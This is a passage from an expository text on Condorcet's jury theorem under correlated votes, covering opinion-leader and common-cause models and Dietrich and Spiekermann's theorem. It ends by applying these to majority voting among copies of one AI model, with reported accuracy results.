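For p = 2/3, Ladha's bound for an unlimited group is (1/4)² = 0.0625. The correlation here is four times that, and the majority still beats one voter. A correlation below the bound guarantees that the majority beats one voter, but a higher correlation doesn't rule it out. The effective number of votes is quite a good guide in this case. It can't exceed 4, and four independent voters with p = 2/3 who settle ties by tossing a coin are right with probability 0.741, close to the 0.75 of the unlimited Pólya group.

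The row for p = 1/3 shows the same weakening when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A majority of independent voters would almost surely be wrong, while the correlated majority is right a quarter of the time. That is still worse than a single voter, who is right a third of the time.

When p is 2/3, the Pólya majority improves on one voter because every value of q above 1/2 is more likely than its mirror image, 1 − q. Majority voting raises accuracy at the higher value by exactly as much as it lowers it at the mirror image, so the group gains overall. The majority beats a single voter in any exchangeable group where q is distributed this way, at any correlation below 1.

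Kaniovski notes that a group in a model like Berg's urn can lock in on the wrong answer. Suppose that the first three voters in the example with p = 2/3 are all wrong. The urn then holds two white balls and four black ones, and the probability that an unlimited group ends up with a correct majority drops from 0.75 to about 0.19. But the same votes would have the same probabilities if nobody influenced anyone and q were simply low on that question, so one can't tell from the votes whether the members copied one another or faced a hard question.

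### An opinion leader

In another model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, a leader who doesn't vote forms an opinion. Each voter adopts that opinion with probability π and otherwise judges independently. The leader and the voters are equally competent.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the correlation between votes in this model. Two people's votes depend on each other only when both follow the leader, which happens with probability π², so ρ = π². If each voter follows the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and if each does so a tenth of the time, it is only 0.01.

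When the leader is right, a voter is right with probability p + π(1 − p), which is above 1/2 if p is. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only with probability p(1 − π). With an unlimited number of voters, the majority can overrule a wrong leader only if p(1 − π) is above 1/2, that is, if π is below (p − 1/2)/p. Otherwise the majority always agrees with the leader and is right with probability p, the same as a single voter. In terms of correlation, the threshold is ρ = ((p − 1/2)/p)². Karge's theorem gives the same threshold for two answers.

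This is also the limit of Ladha's bound. For any correlation above the bound, there is a group with unlimited voters whose majority is no more accurate than one voter. So no condition that uses only p and ρ could allow more correlation than Ladha's and still ensure that large groups improve on their members.

With p = 0.6, the threshold for π is 1/6. If π = 0.16, each voter is right with probability 0.504 when the leader is wrong, so the majority of an unlimited number of voters is certain to be right. If π = 0.17, that probability falls to 0.498, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. The change is more gradual with finitely many voters. With 1,001 voters and π = 0.16, the majority corrects a mistaken leader only about 60% of the time, because 0.504 is so close to one half.

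Karge's theorem also covers questions with more than two answers. The worst case is a leader who backs the correct answer's strongest rival. If the correct answer is ahead of this rival by Δ among voters who don't follow the leader, it stays ahead overall when (1 − π)Δ exceeds π, or equivalently when π is below Δ/(1 + Δ). If 40% of voters would choose the correct answer on their own and 30% the rival, a leader who sways more than one voter in eleven can reverse the result.

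The leader need not be as competent as the voters. Karge shows that if the leader's competence is p̂, each voter's competence becomes a mixture, μ = πp̂ + (1 − π)p, and the correlation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\pi^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose that voters who are right with probability 0.6 on their own follow a leader half the time. If the leader is right only half the time, each voter's competence falls to 0.55, and an unlimited majority does worse than its members because it always sides with the leader and so is right only 50% of the time. If the leader is right 90% of the time, each voter's competence rises to 0.75, and a majority of eleven voters is right with probability 0.90, compared with 0.753 for eleven independent voters with p = 0.6. A good leader can therefore make a small group more accurate despite the correlation. In a very large group, independent voters would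 be nearly certain to be right, while voters who followed the leader would be right only 90% of the time. Pivato reports that the philosopher David Estlund similarly concluded in 1994 that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions.

### Why pairwise correlations don't settle the result

Voters in a Pólya group and followers of an equally competent leader can both have a competence of 2/3 and a pairwise correlation of 1/4. As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's probability of being right approaches 75% in the Pólya group and 67% in the group with a leader. These limits differ because a majority's accuracy depends on how often larger numbers of voters are right together, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

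Kaniovski measured how much difference this can make with only three jurors, each right 75% of the time, and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Independent jurors would have a correct majority with probability 0.844. With the correlation, the probability can be anything from 0.70 to 0.90:

| What happens on a question | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 0.55 | 0.45 |
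| Exactly two are right | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Exactly one is right | 0.30 | 0 |
| None is right | 0 | 0.10 |
| The majority is right | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In both cases, any two jurors are both right 60% of the time. In the worst case, errors come in pairs, and two wrong jurors are just enough to outvote the third, so the majority is right less often than a single juror. In the best case, the jurors are sometimes all wrong at once, which is one more wrong vote than a wrong majority needs, and their other errors occur alone and don't change the verdict. The majority is then right more often than it would be if the votes were independent, even though the correlation is positive.

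Competences and pairwise correlations do not fully determine the result. Eleven voters have 2,048 possible patterns of right and wrong votes, each with its own probability, so specifying 11 competences and 55 pairwise correlations leaves 1,981 quantities undetermined. Kaniovski compared three ways of setting the remaining quantities for the three jurors. Setting all correlations among three or more voters to zero gives a correct majority with probability 0.788. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds the least information beyond the known figures, gives 0.804. Choosing the distribution closest to independence, in the least-squares sense, gives 0.844, the same as with no correlation. He proved that, when the voters are alike, correlation never affects the accuracy of a simple majority under this last method, as long as the method yields a valid distribution.

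Kaniovski also found that enlarging a group can make its majority less accurate, assuming that only pairs of votes are correlated. By his formula, when p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the majority is right with probability 0.634 in a group of three and 0.652 in a group of seven. The probability then drops to 0.643 for eleven voters and 0.594 for nineteen, which is below a single voter's accuracy.

He proved that extra voters help again once the group is large enough, but that size is hard to reach because the assumption limits how strongly votes in a large group can be correlated. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, it allows at most 21 voters. At ρ = 0.036, accuracy falls slightly between 31 and 43 voters and then rises again. The decline is specific to this family of distributions. In the Pólya example with p = 2/3, which has a much higher correlation, each added pair of voters raises accuracy.

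### The Gaussian error floor

Studies of AI models often describe shared errors with a model that uses normally distributed scores. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, take it from credit risk, where it is known as the Vasicek model. Each voter has a hidden score made up of a part W that everybody shares and a part ε that belongs to that voter alone:

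$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{latent}}}\;W + \sqrt{1-\rho_{\text{latent}}}\;\varepsilon_i$$

All these parts are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ<sub>latent</sub> is the correlation between two voters' scores. A voter is right if their score is at most Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so each voter is right with probability p. W represents the question's difficulty, and a high W makes every voter more likely to err.

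In a very large group, half of the individual parts ε are below zero. More than half of the voters are therefore right exactly when the shared part, √ρ<sub>latent</sub> W, is below the cutoff. The probability that an unlimited majority is wrong is the probability that W is too high for this:

$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{latent}}}}\right)$$

For p = 0.8 the cutoff is 0.84. With a latent correlation of 0.59, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between open-weight language models from different families, dividing by √0.59 gives 1.10. The floor is then about 14%, so even an unlimited number of such voters reduces the error only from 20% to 14%. The floor is about 3% if the latent correlation is 0.2 and about 17% if it is 0.8. Less competent voters gain less, with the error falling only from 40% to 37% for p = 0.6 and a latent correlation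 of 0.59. If p is below 1/2, the same formula gives an error higher than one voter's but below 100%.

The latent correlation differs from the correlation of votes because a yes/no vote records only whether a score is above or below the cutoff, which hides much of the agreement between scores. At p = 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of votes of about 0.36. Using 0.36 by mistake in the formula for the floor would give 8% instead of 14%. The formula for the effective number of votes does use the correlation of votes, and here it gives at most about 2.8.

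Li and Hai also prove that replacing majority rule with another voting rule can't remove the error entirely. In their model, voters approve or reject a proposal that is either good or bad. If votes are positively correlated for both kinds of proposal, any share of approving votes can come from either kind, so no rule based only on the votes can always tell them apart.

The floor depends on the normal distribution as well as on the correlation. W has no upper limit, so there are always some questions hard enough to mislead most of the voters. Other assumptions about how competence varies lead to very different results, even if the average competence is 0.8 and the correlation of votes is 0.36 in each case:

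| How competence varies from question to question | Error of one voter | Error of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 41% of questions, 1 on the rest | 20% | 0% |
| One-factor Gaussian model, latent correlation 0.59 | 20% | 14% |
| Opinion leader with π = 0.6: 0.32 when the leader is wrong, 0.92 when right | 20% | 20% |
| 0.49 on 38% of questions, 0.99 on the rest | 20% | 38% |

The top and bottom rows differ mainly in whether voters do slightly better or slightly worse than a coin flip on the hard questions, and p and ρ don't determine which.

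## Votes with a common cause

Voters can be right and wrong together even if none influences another. Suppose the three engineers review the software in separate rooms and vote in secret, but they all read the same documentation, which describes one function wrongly. If one engineer misses the flaw, the documentation is a likely reason, so the other two are more likely to have missed it too.

A common cause of votes is any factor that influences two or more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, such as a witness report; shared ways of thinking, which come from a common language or method; and circumstances such as noise or heat, which have nothing to do with the question but affect how well people judge. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. The government keeps the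 economists from talking to one another, but they all see the same bank balance sheets, which look healthier than they are. They may also all assume that the market prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) are only weakly correlated. Even the weather could affect their votes by giving them all a headache.

Common causes usually make votes positively correlated. A problem here means a particular question together with everything that influences all the voters. Suppose that voters are right with probability 0.8 on 70% of problems and with probability 0.2 on the other 30%, where their shared evidence is misleading. Over all problems, each voter is right 62% of the time. If one voter is right, the probability that the evidence was sound rises from 0.70 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, so another voter is right with probability 0.74. If the first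 voter is wrong, the probability of sound evidence drops to 0.37, and another voter is right with probability 0.42. The correlation between votes is 0.32, even if the voters have never met.

### The causal graph

In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle that if things tend to occur together although none of them affects another, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears when that cause is held fixed. Dietrich and List (2004) give a medical example in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Patients with a sore throat are more likely to have a fever, because flu can cause both. But if the two symptoms have no other common cause, then among patients with flu, those with a sore throat are no more likely to have a fever than the rest, and the same is true among patients without flu.

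A causal graph shows which causes are common. Each factor is a point, and arrows run from a cause to whatever it directly affects. In the graph for Condorcet's theorem, an arrow runs from the correct answer to each vote. Nothing else connects the votes, so they are independent once the correct answer is fixed. When all the jurors in a trial see the same evidence, the graph has an extra point for the evidence between the correct answer and the votes. One arrow runs from the correct answer to the evidence, and another runs from the evidence to each vote.

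The temperature of the courtroom has an arrow to every vote but no connection to the correct answer. One juror's bad night's sleep has an arrow only to that juror's vote. A factor is a common cause if a path of arrows leads from it to at least two votes. The evidence, the temperature and the correct answer are therefore common causes, while the bad night's sleep is a private cause.

Most modern versions of the jury theorem require votes to be independent only given the correct answer. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) uses an example to show why this condition usually fails. Suppose that A is correct but 99 of the first 100 voters choose B. Something has probably misled them, and it will probably mislead the next voter too. If votes were independent given the correct answer, those 99 mistakes would not make the next voter any more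 likely to choose B.

Fixing the common causes without the correct answer isn't always enough either. Suppose people in central London judge whether the streets are wet in Windsor, a town to the west, by looking out of the window. The weather over south-east England affects both their votes and the streets of Windsor, but the streets affect nobody's vote. Once the London weather is fixed, the votes are independent, but the voters are still right or wrong together, depending on whether it has rained in Windsor too. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that a jury theorem needs the events of voters being right to be independent, not just their opinions. They therefore include both the correct answer and all the common causes in the problem.

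Under this definition of the problem, the votes are independent given the problem in most causal graphs. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe three exceptions. Voters may copy one another, the votes may influence the correct answer, or the correct answer may result from facts that are each known to only one voter. As an example of the third, suppose two parties will form a coalition only if both want it, and one voter has studied party A and another party B. If no coalition forms but the voter who studied A predicted one, party A was probably willing, so party B probably refused, and the voter who studied B is probably right. One voter's mistake then makes the other more likely to be right, even given the problem.

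### When all jurors see the same evidence

Most legal systems require jurors to use only the evidence presented in court, so an additional juror brings another reading of that evidence but no new evidence. Dietrich and List built a model around this fact.

They compare the jurors with an ideal observer, who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty but interprets the evidence as well as possible. A juror's competence in this model is the probability of voting as the ideal observer would. It always exceeds 1/2 but can depend on the evidence, and might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. The evidence is misleading if it would lead even the ideal observer to the wrong verdict, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime.

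Jurors vote independently given the evidence, so Condorcet's theorem applies to the question of what the evidence suggests. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, and the probability that the majority is correct tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability may differ between guilty and innocent defendants, so each case has its own limit.

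If every juror has competence p whatever the evidence, and the evidence is sound with probability s, the majority is right with probability

$$s\,P_n(p) + (1-s)\,[1-P_n(p)]$$

where P<sub>n</sub>(p) is Condorcet's formula. The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading and most jurors misread it, which gives the correct verdict by accident. With s = 0.9 and p = 0.7, one juror is right 66% of the time, a majority of 11 about 84% and a majority of 101 about 90%. A thousand more jurors would add almost nothing.

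The model also limits how confident anyone can be after hearing the verdict. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote, and that the evidence misleads 10% of the time in either case. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a unanimous guilty vote by eleven jurors with p = 0.7 makes the odds of guilt about 11,000 to 1. In Dietrich and List's model, the same vote makes the probability of guilt just under 0.9, and further guilty votes can't raise it above 0.9. If the law demands 95% certainty, even a unanimous vote can't justify a conviction, however large the jury. In a large jury, a split of about 70 to 30 is almost as convincing as a unanimous vote, because it already makes clear which way the evidence points.

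The limit would disappear if every voter could gather independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If each test is more often right than wrong, and the results are independent given whether the patient has the virus, the majority of a large enough group of doctors will almost certainly reach the correct diagnosis. But something in the patient's physiology may distort all the tests, and running more of them would not remove that common cause.

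### The conditional jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes this reasoning in a conditional jury theorem. One first chooses which facts to hold fixed. They might be just the correct answer, the answer and the evidence, or everything that influences more than one voter. The theorem then has two premises:

- **Conditional independence.** For every possible set of these facts, whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.
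- **Conditional competence.** For every possible set of these facts, each voter is right with probability above 1/2, and this probability is the same for all voters.

If both hold, a majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and tends to 1, as in Condorcet's theorem. The theorem applies for each set of facts, so accuracy rises towards 1 for every set, and so does the average over all sets.

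Votes can be conditionally independent and still be correlated overall. In the earlier example with competence 0.55 on half of all questions and 0.65 on the other half, the votes were correlated, but the majority of a large group was still almost certain to be right.

Conditional competence is a stronger requirement than being right more often than not on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate experts who vote on whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The claim is so specific that experts may reject it even when it is true, because the evidence fits 2.2 or 2.4 degrees almost as well. They are then right nearly all the time when the claim is false and mostly wrong when it is true. Their average competence is high because such a precise claim is rarely true, but conditional competence fails even when we condition only on the correct answer.

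### The tension between independence and competence

Dietrich found that the two premises, conditional independence and conditional competence, are almost never both plausible when the same facts are held fixed. Suppose only the correct answer is fixed. Conditional competence is then plausible in an ordinary court, because judges who decide many criminal cases are probably right in most of them, whether the defendants are guilty or innocent. But the evidence still varies from case to case, and since all the judges see the same evidence, their votes aren't independent.

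If one instead fixes the evidence, the deliberations, the temperature and every other common cause, independence becomes plausible, because only private causes such as sleep still vary. But each set of fixed facts now describes one particular case, and in some cases an apparently honest witness is lying. Judges are mostly wrong in those cases, so conditional competence fails. Fixing fewer facts leaves a source of correlation. A defence of the theorem uses "probability" in two senses if it justifies competence over cases in general but independence within a single case.

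Dietrich notes that we know independence fails when the problem varies. By contrast, competence may well exceed 1/2 when the problem is fixed, but nobody can tell without already knowing the correct answer.

Fixing everything that voters share can also leave hardly anything to chance. If voters share all their evidence and each interprets it with perfect rationality, private factors such as tiredness make no difference, and each vote is certain once the problem is fixed. If the voters also interpret evidence alike, they are all right or all wrong. Their problem-specific competence is then exactly 1 or 0, so a majority of a thousand voters is no more reliable than a single voter.

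The plausible versions of the two premises are independence given the problem and competence on average over problems. Dietrich and Spiekermann show with an example that larger groups can be less reliable than smaller ones when both hold, so they replaced average competence with a different condition.

### Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem

Let q again be the voters' problem-specific competence. The theorem assumes the following:

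- **Independence given the problem.** For any given problem, whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.
- **Tendency to competence.** On any given problem, q is the same for all voters. For every ε greater than 0 and at most 1/2, q is at least as likely to equal 1/2 + ε as to equal 1/2 − ε.

Voters must therefore have competence 0.6 on at least as many problems as competence 0.4, 0.9 on at least as many as 0.1, and so on for every pair of competences that sum to 1. If q varies continuously, the condition applies to the probability densities at the two points instead.

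Under these premises, the probability P<sub>n</sub> that the majority of an odd number n of voters is right never falls as n increases, and

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n = P\!\left(q>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,P\!\left(q=\tfrac12\right)$$

This is the same limit as for exchangeable votes. It equals the probability that q exceeds 1/2 plus half the probability that the problem is neutral, meaning that q is exactly 1/2. The limit is 1 only if q exceeds 1/2 on practically every problem. In that case the conditional theorem applies, and the majority of a large group is almost certainly right.

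Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the second premise with a distribution in which competence is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. Each competence level p above 1/2 is more common than 1 − p. A single voter is right 57% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right 65% of the time, because competence is above 1/2 on 65% of problems.

The proof begins with one fixed problem. The voters are independent there and all have competence q, so their majority is right with probability P<sub>n</sub>(q), by Condorcet's formula. The next step is to average over problems, pairing each competence c above 1/2 with its mirror image 1 − c. On a problem with competence 1 − c, the majority is right with probability 1 − P<sub>n</sub>(c), by the reversed theorem. Collecting the terms gives

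$$P_n = P\!\left(q<\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12 P\!\left(q=\tfrac12\right)+\sum_{c>1/2}\big[P(q=c)-P(q=1-c)\big]\,P_n(c)$$

Only P<sub>n</sub>(c) depends on the size of the group, and it never falls as voters join. The difference in square brackets is never negative, because of the tendency to competence, so the sum never falls either. As n grows, P<sub>n</sub>(c) tends to 1, so the sum tends to the probability that q is above 1/2 minus the probability that it is below. Adding the first two terms gives the limit.

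The proof needs the tendency to competence only to show that accuracy never falls as the group grows. The limit follows from independence and equal competence alone, so the same formula holds even for groups that get worse as they grow. Given the tendency to competence, accuracy stays constant if high and low competence are exactly balanced, and strictly rises if at least one competence level p between 1/2 and 1 is more common than 1 − p. Problems that every voter is certain to get right, or certain to get wrong, do not affect this growth, because a majority does as well on them as a single voter.

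A version for interchangeable (exchangeable) voters needs no list of common causes. It replaces q with the hidden competence that de Finetti's theorem supplies, and it holds if that competence tends to exceed 1/2 in the same sense. This generalizes Ladha's 1993 result, which covered symmetric single-peaked distributions and beta distributions, both with an average above 1/2, and distributions that lie entirely above 1/2. Ladha concluded that the majority beats a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that the majority's accuracy never falls when two more voters join. They also correct Ladha's conclusion for voters who are always right, since a majority of them can't beat a single one.

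This version of the theorem suits an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes one voter from another. The probabilities then express the observer's beliefs about the group, and the observer can use the theorem to judge how much more to trust a larger group.

### A group that improves and a group that gets worse

In the example of misleading evidence above, competence is 0.8 on 70% of problems and 0.2 on 30%. These values are mirror images, and the higher one is more common, so the theorem applies. Dietrich and Spiekermann's own example of failure has economists who are right with probability 0.99 on easy questions and 0.49 on difficult ones, with both kinds equally common. Here competence 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never, so the tendency to competence fails. The majority is right with these probabilities:

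| Problem-specific competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on 70%, 0.2 on 30% | 0.620 | 0.658 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.99 on 50%, 0.49 on 50% | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.710 | 0.632 | 0.500 |

The correlation of votes is about 0.32 in both rows, so it can't explain why one group improves and the other gets worse. The economists get worse even though they are individually more competent, because their competence exceeds 1/2 on only half of the questions, and the majority of an unlimited group gets the other half wrong.

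The economists' accuracy falls because additional voters change the result only when the vote is close. On an easy question, three economists already have a correct majority 99.97% of the time, so adding more barely helps. On a difficult question the vote is usually close, and each added pair makes the wrong side slightly more likely to win. Going from one economist to three still gains more on easy questions than it loses on difficult ones. Each pair after that loses more than it gains, but the decline is slow because each economist is only one percentage point less likely than a coin flip to be right on a difficult question. A majority of 101 economists is still right 71% of the time.

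In the other group, a close vote is just as likely at competence 0.8 as at 0.2. Additional voters help on the 70% of problems where competence is 0.8 and do equal harm per problem on the 30% where it is 0.2, so the group gains at every size. The gains shrink quickly because few votes are close at these levels of competence once there are a dozen voters.

The tendency to competence is sufficient for steady improvement but not necessary. It fails if competence is 0.6 on 80% of problems and 0.3 on the other 20%, because 0.3 is then more common than 0.7. Accuracy still rises with every added pair of voters, from 0.54 towards 0.80, because close votes are more common at 0.6 than at 0.3.

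### Why believe in a tendency to competence?

Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly argue that competent people are more likely to be right than wrong on most problems in their field. Most economists got the 2009 recession wrong, but few forecasts are that hard. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their judgments.

Both arguments support something weaker than the premise. The economists in the table are right 74% of the time, so reversing all their judgments would leave them right 26% of the time. To gain from reversing, they would have to know which questions are difficult. Even if most problems aren't misleading, a competence of 0.51 could still be less common than one of 0.49.

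Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in a footnote that a distribution with only the two values 0.49 and 0.99 is artificial. They expect the premise to be plausible for more realistic distributions, such as those that cover the whole range from 0 to 1. But a majority can also do worse than a single voter when competence varies continuously. If competence is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 on half of the problems and between 0.4 and 0.5 on the rest, a single voter is right 70% of the time and an unlimited majority 50%. Adding a few problems at every other level of competence would hardly change these figures. Such a distribution could arise in any field where most questions are either routine or slightly misleading.

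Dietrich and List's model gives a better reason to believe the premise. Suppose a voter matches the ideal observer with probability 0.7 on a certain kind of evidence. The voter's competence is then 0.7 if the evidence is sound and 0.3, the mirror image, if it is misleading. If the ideal observer always picks the answer that the evidence makes more probable, evidence of each kind is sound at least as often as it is misleading. Every competence level above 1/2 is then at least as common as its mirror image, which is the tendency to competence.

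On this account, the premise can fail only if the voters share a tendency to misread the evidence that makes them more likely to disagree with the ideal observer than to agree. A common fallacy could cause this, as could the economists' false assumption about credit default swaps. Dietrich and List exclude such cases by assuming that every juror interprets every body of evidence correctly more often than not. The tendency to competence is therefore a safer assumption for voters with poor information than for voters who share a mistaken theory.

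The premise also depends on which problems reach a vote. Suppose that a company's reviewers have competence 0.8 on the 70% of its cases that are straightforward and 0.2 on the rest. If the company settles 50 of every 70 straightforward cases without a vote, only 40% of the remaining cases are straightforward. A single reviewer is then right 44% of the time and a large majority 40%. The reviewers satisfy the premise over all the company's cases but not over the cases they vote on.

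Testing the premise takes many votes on each of many problems whose correct answers are known. A hundred independent votes on a problem give an estimate of competence with a standard error of about five percentage points, enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.2. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.49 takes roughly 10,000 votes per problem. Differences that small hardly affect small groups, so a mistake about them matters only in very large groups.

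### Raising the limit

Condorcet's theorem suggests that a group can make up for its members' modest competence by growing. When votes have common causes, growth can bring the group's accuracy closer to a limit but not past it. That limit rises only if fewer problems are misleading, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education and discussion matter more than the classical theorem implies.

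Discussion makes votes dependent, which violates an assumption of the classical theorem. Here, discussion counts as part of the problem, along with the other common causes, so votes can still be independent given the problem, but only if people make up their own minds afterward and don't copy someone's vote. The effect of discussion on the majority then depends on how it changes competence. In the example with competence 0.8 and 0.2, if discussion turned a third of the misleading problems into problems on which voters are right 80% of the time, the limit would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that discussion can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people adopt one another's opinions. If discussion instead made another 10% of all problems misleading, the limit would fall to 0.60.

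### When competence differs between voters

The theorem assumes that all voters have the same competence on each problem. Without this assumption, adding weaker voters can make the majority less accurate, as it did when two reviewers of competence 0.55 joined an expert of competence 0.9. The loss is larger if 100 people whose competence is only negligibly above 1/2 join the expert. The expert's vote then matters only when the others split 50 to 50, which happens about 8% of the time, and the majority is right with probability 0.53. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the competence of new members approaches 1/2 fast enough, the majority's accuracy can fall to 1/2 as the group grows.

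When voters differ in competence, the limit holds more generally than the steady improvement does. Owen and colleagues' theorem on average competence lets one replace q in the limit with the voters' average competence on the problem, except on problems where that average is close to 1/2.

Choosing members at random can restore the steady improvement with group size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests comparing groups drawn anonymously from a population instead of adding ever weaker members to an existing group. If one draws each voter independently from a large pool, every voter's probability of being right on a given problem equals the pool's average competence on it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem then applies as long as that average tends to exceed 1/2. This justifies choosing a larger random group over a smaller one, but it doesn't show that a random group beats a panel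 of known experts.

The limit can also be higher when different problems mislead different voters. Suppose a large pool contains two kinds of voter in equal numbers. Each kind is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of problems and 0.2 on the other 30%, so a single voter is right 69% of the time. If the same problems mislead both kinds, the majority of a large group is right 70% of the time, barely more often than a single voter.

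If problems mislead the two kinds independently, only 9% of problems mislead both. On the 42% that mislead just one kind, average competence is 0.55, so the majority of a large enough group is almost always right there too. A majority of 11 voters drawn from the pool is right with probability 0.76, a majority of 101 with probability 0.84 and a majority of 1,001 with probability 0.91. Adding more voters from the same pool can't raise the probability above 0.91, because the majority would still be wrong on the 9% of problems that mislead both kinds.

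## Many copies of one AI model voting

The easiest way to get twenty opinions from AI is to run one model twenty times. The twenty agents then have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. They usually also get the same instructions and read the same files.

### The causal graph for copies

Suppose three copies of one model replace the three engineers who review the software. In the causal graph, the weights, the instructions, the question and the code under review each have an arrow to all three votes. The only private cause of each vote is the randomness in how that copy picks its words.

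When copies of a model answer the same problem without communicating, only the random draws used to sample their answers differ. Their votes are therefore independent given the problem, and because the copies are identical, they have the same problem-specific competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann had to assume both properties for human voters, but for these copies both follow from how the software works. The tendency to competence doesn't follow, because it depends on what the model has learned.

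Across problems, the votes can still be strongly correlated. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on three quarters of all questions, and 15% of the time on the remaining quarter, where it has learned something false. Each copy is right 75% of the time overall, and the correlation between two copies' votes is 0.64. The correlation arises because questions differ and the copies, which share the same weights, react alike to those differences.

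In this example, a majority vote among an unlimited number of copies leaves overall accuracy at 75%. It corrects the model's occasional errors on three quarters of the questions, raising accuracy there from 95% to 100%, but on the rest, where the model is usually wrong, it lowers accuracy from 15% to 0%.

### The most-frequent-answer limit

The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as the number of copies grows, the accuracy of a plurality vote approaches the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

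This follows from comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer on a single problem. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the gap δ between the probabilities of the two answers, and the correct answer gets more votes than the wrong one if the scores sum to more than zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can fall from its expected value. If δ is positive, it implies that the correct answer fails to get more votes with probability at most e<sup>−nδ²/2</sup> for n samples. If δ is negative, the same inequality implies that the correct answer almost certainly loses when n is large. In a large vote, the correct answer therefore almost certainly wins if it is more probable than every wrong answer, and almost certainly loses if any wrong answer is more probable.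 Averaging over problems gives the limit.

With two possible answers, this is the same limit as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, apart from ties. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a matching result about how fast a vote settles. If the most frequent answer leads the runner-up by a margin γ, and the model ever gives k different answers, the vote returns the most frequent one with probability at least

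$$1-(k-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

If there are four possible answers and the model's most likely answer leads the next by a margin of 0.5, 33 samples guarantee that the vote picks the most likely answer at least 95% of the time. With a margin of 0.2, the guarantee takes 205 samples. These numbers are conservative, but they are the same whether the most likely answer is right or wrong, so a model that strongly favours a wrong answer will settle on it after few samples.

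Fortuna and Bertalanič also limit how much an unlimited vote can change accuracy. On a yes/no problem with competence q, the vote changes accuracy from q to either 1 or 0. That is a change of 1 − q or q, whichever is smaller, and the smaller of the two is never more than 2q(1 − q). Averaging over problems gives

$$|\pi-p|\le 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

where π is the accuracy of an unlimited vote, p the average competence and ρ the correlation of votes. In the example with p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.64, voting can't change accuracy by more than 13.5 percentage points in either direction.

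### Does the limit match real models?

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 3 to 20 billion parameters (another word for weights). Teams of up to 30 copies answered five sets of questions independently, and a plurality vote settled each one. Averaged over the models, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Questions | One copy | Vote of 30 copies | At least one of 30 copies right |
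|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 34.3 | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| The same, with larger numbers | 18.0 | 19.1 | 28.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7 | 32.1 | 47.1 |
| Difficult general knowledge | 52.4 | 52.9 | 67.7 |
| School science | 83.1 | 83.7 | 88.4 |

Choosing the correct answer whenever at least one of the 30 copies gives it would gain 5 to 20 points. Voting gains at most about two, because a correct answer that appears in a few of the 30 samples loses to a wrong one that appears in most of them.

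The researchers then estimated how often each model gives each answer to each question, and used these frequencies to simulate votes by independent copies. Simulated and real teams differed in accuracy by only 0.48 points on average, which is good evidence that the copies are independent given the problem. Across problems, the correlation between copies being right averaged 0.78.

The scores are low partly because the models were instructed to answer before reasoning. Two of the 13 models reason first regardless, and voting by 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. For the other 11, the change was between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

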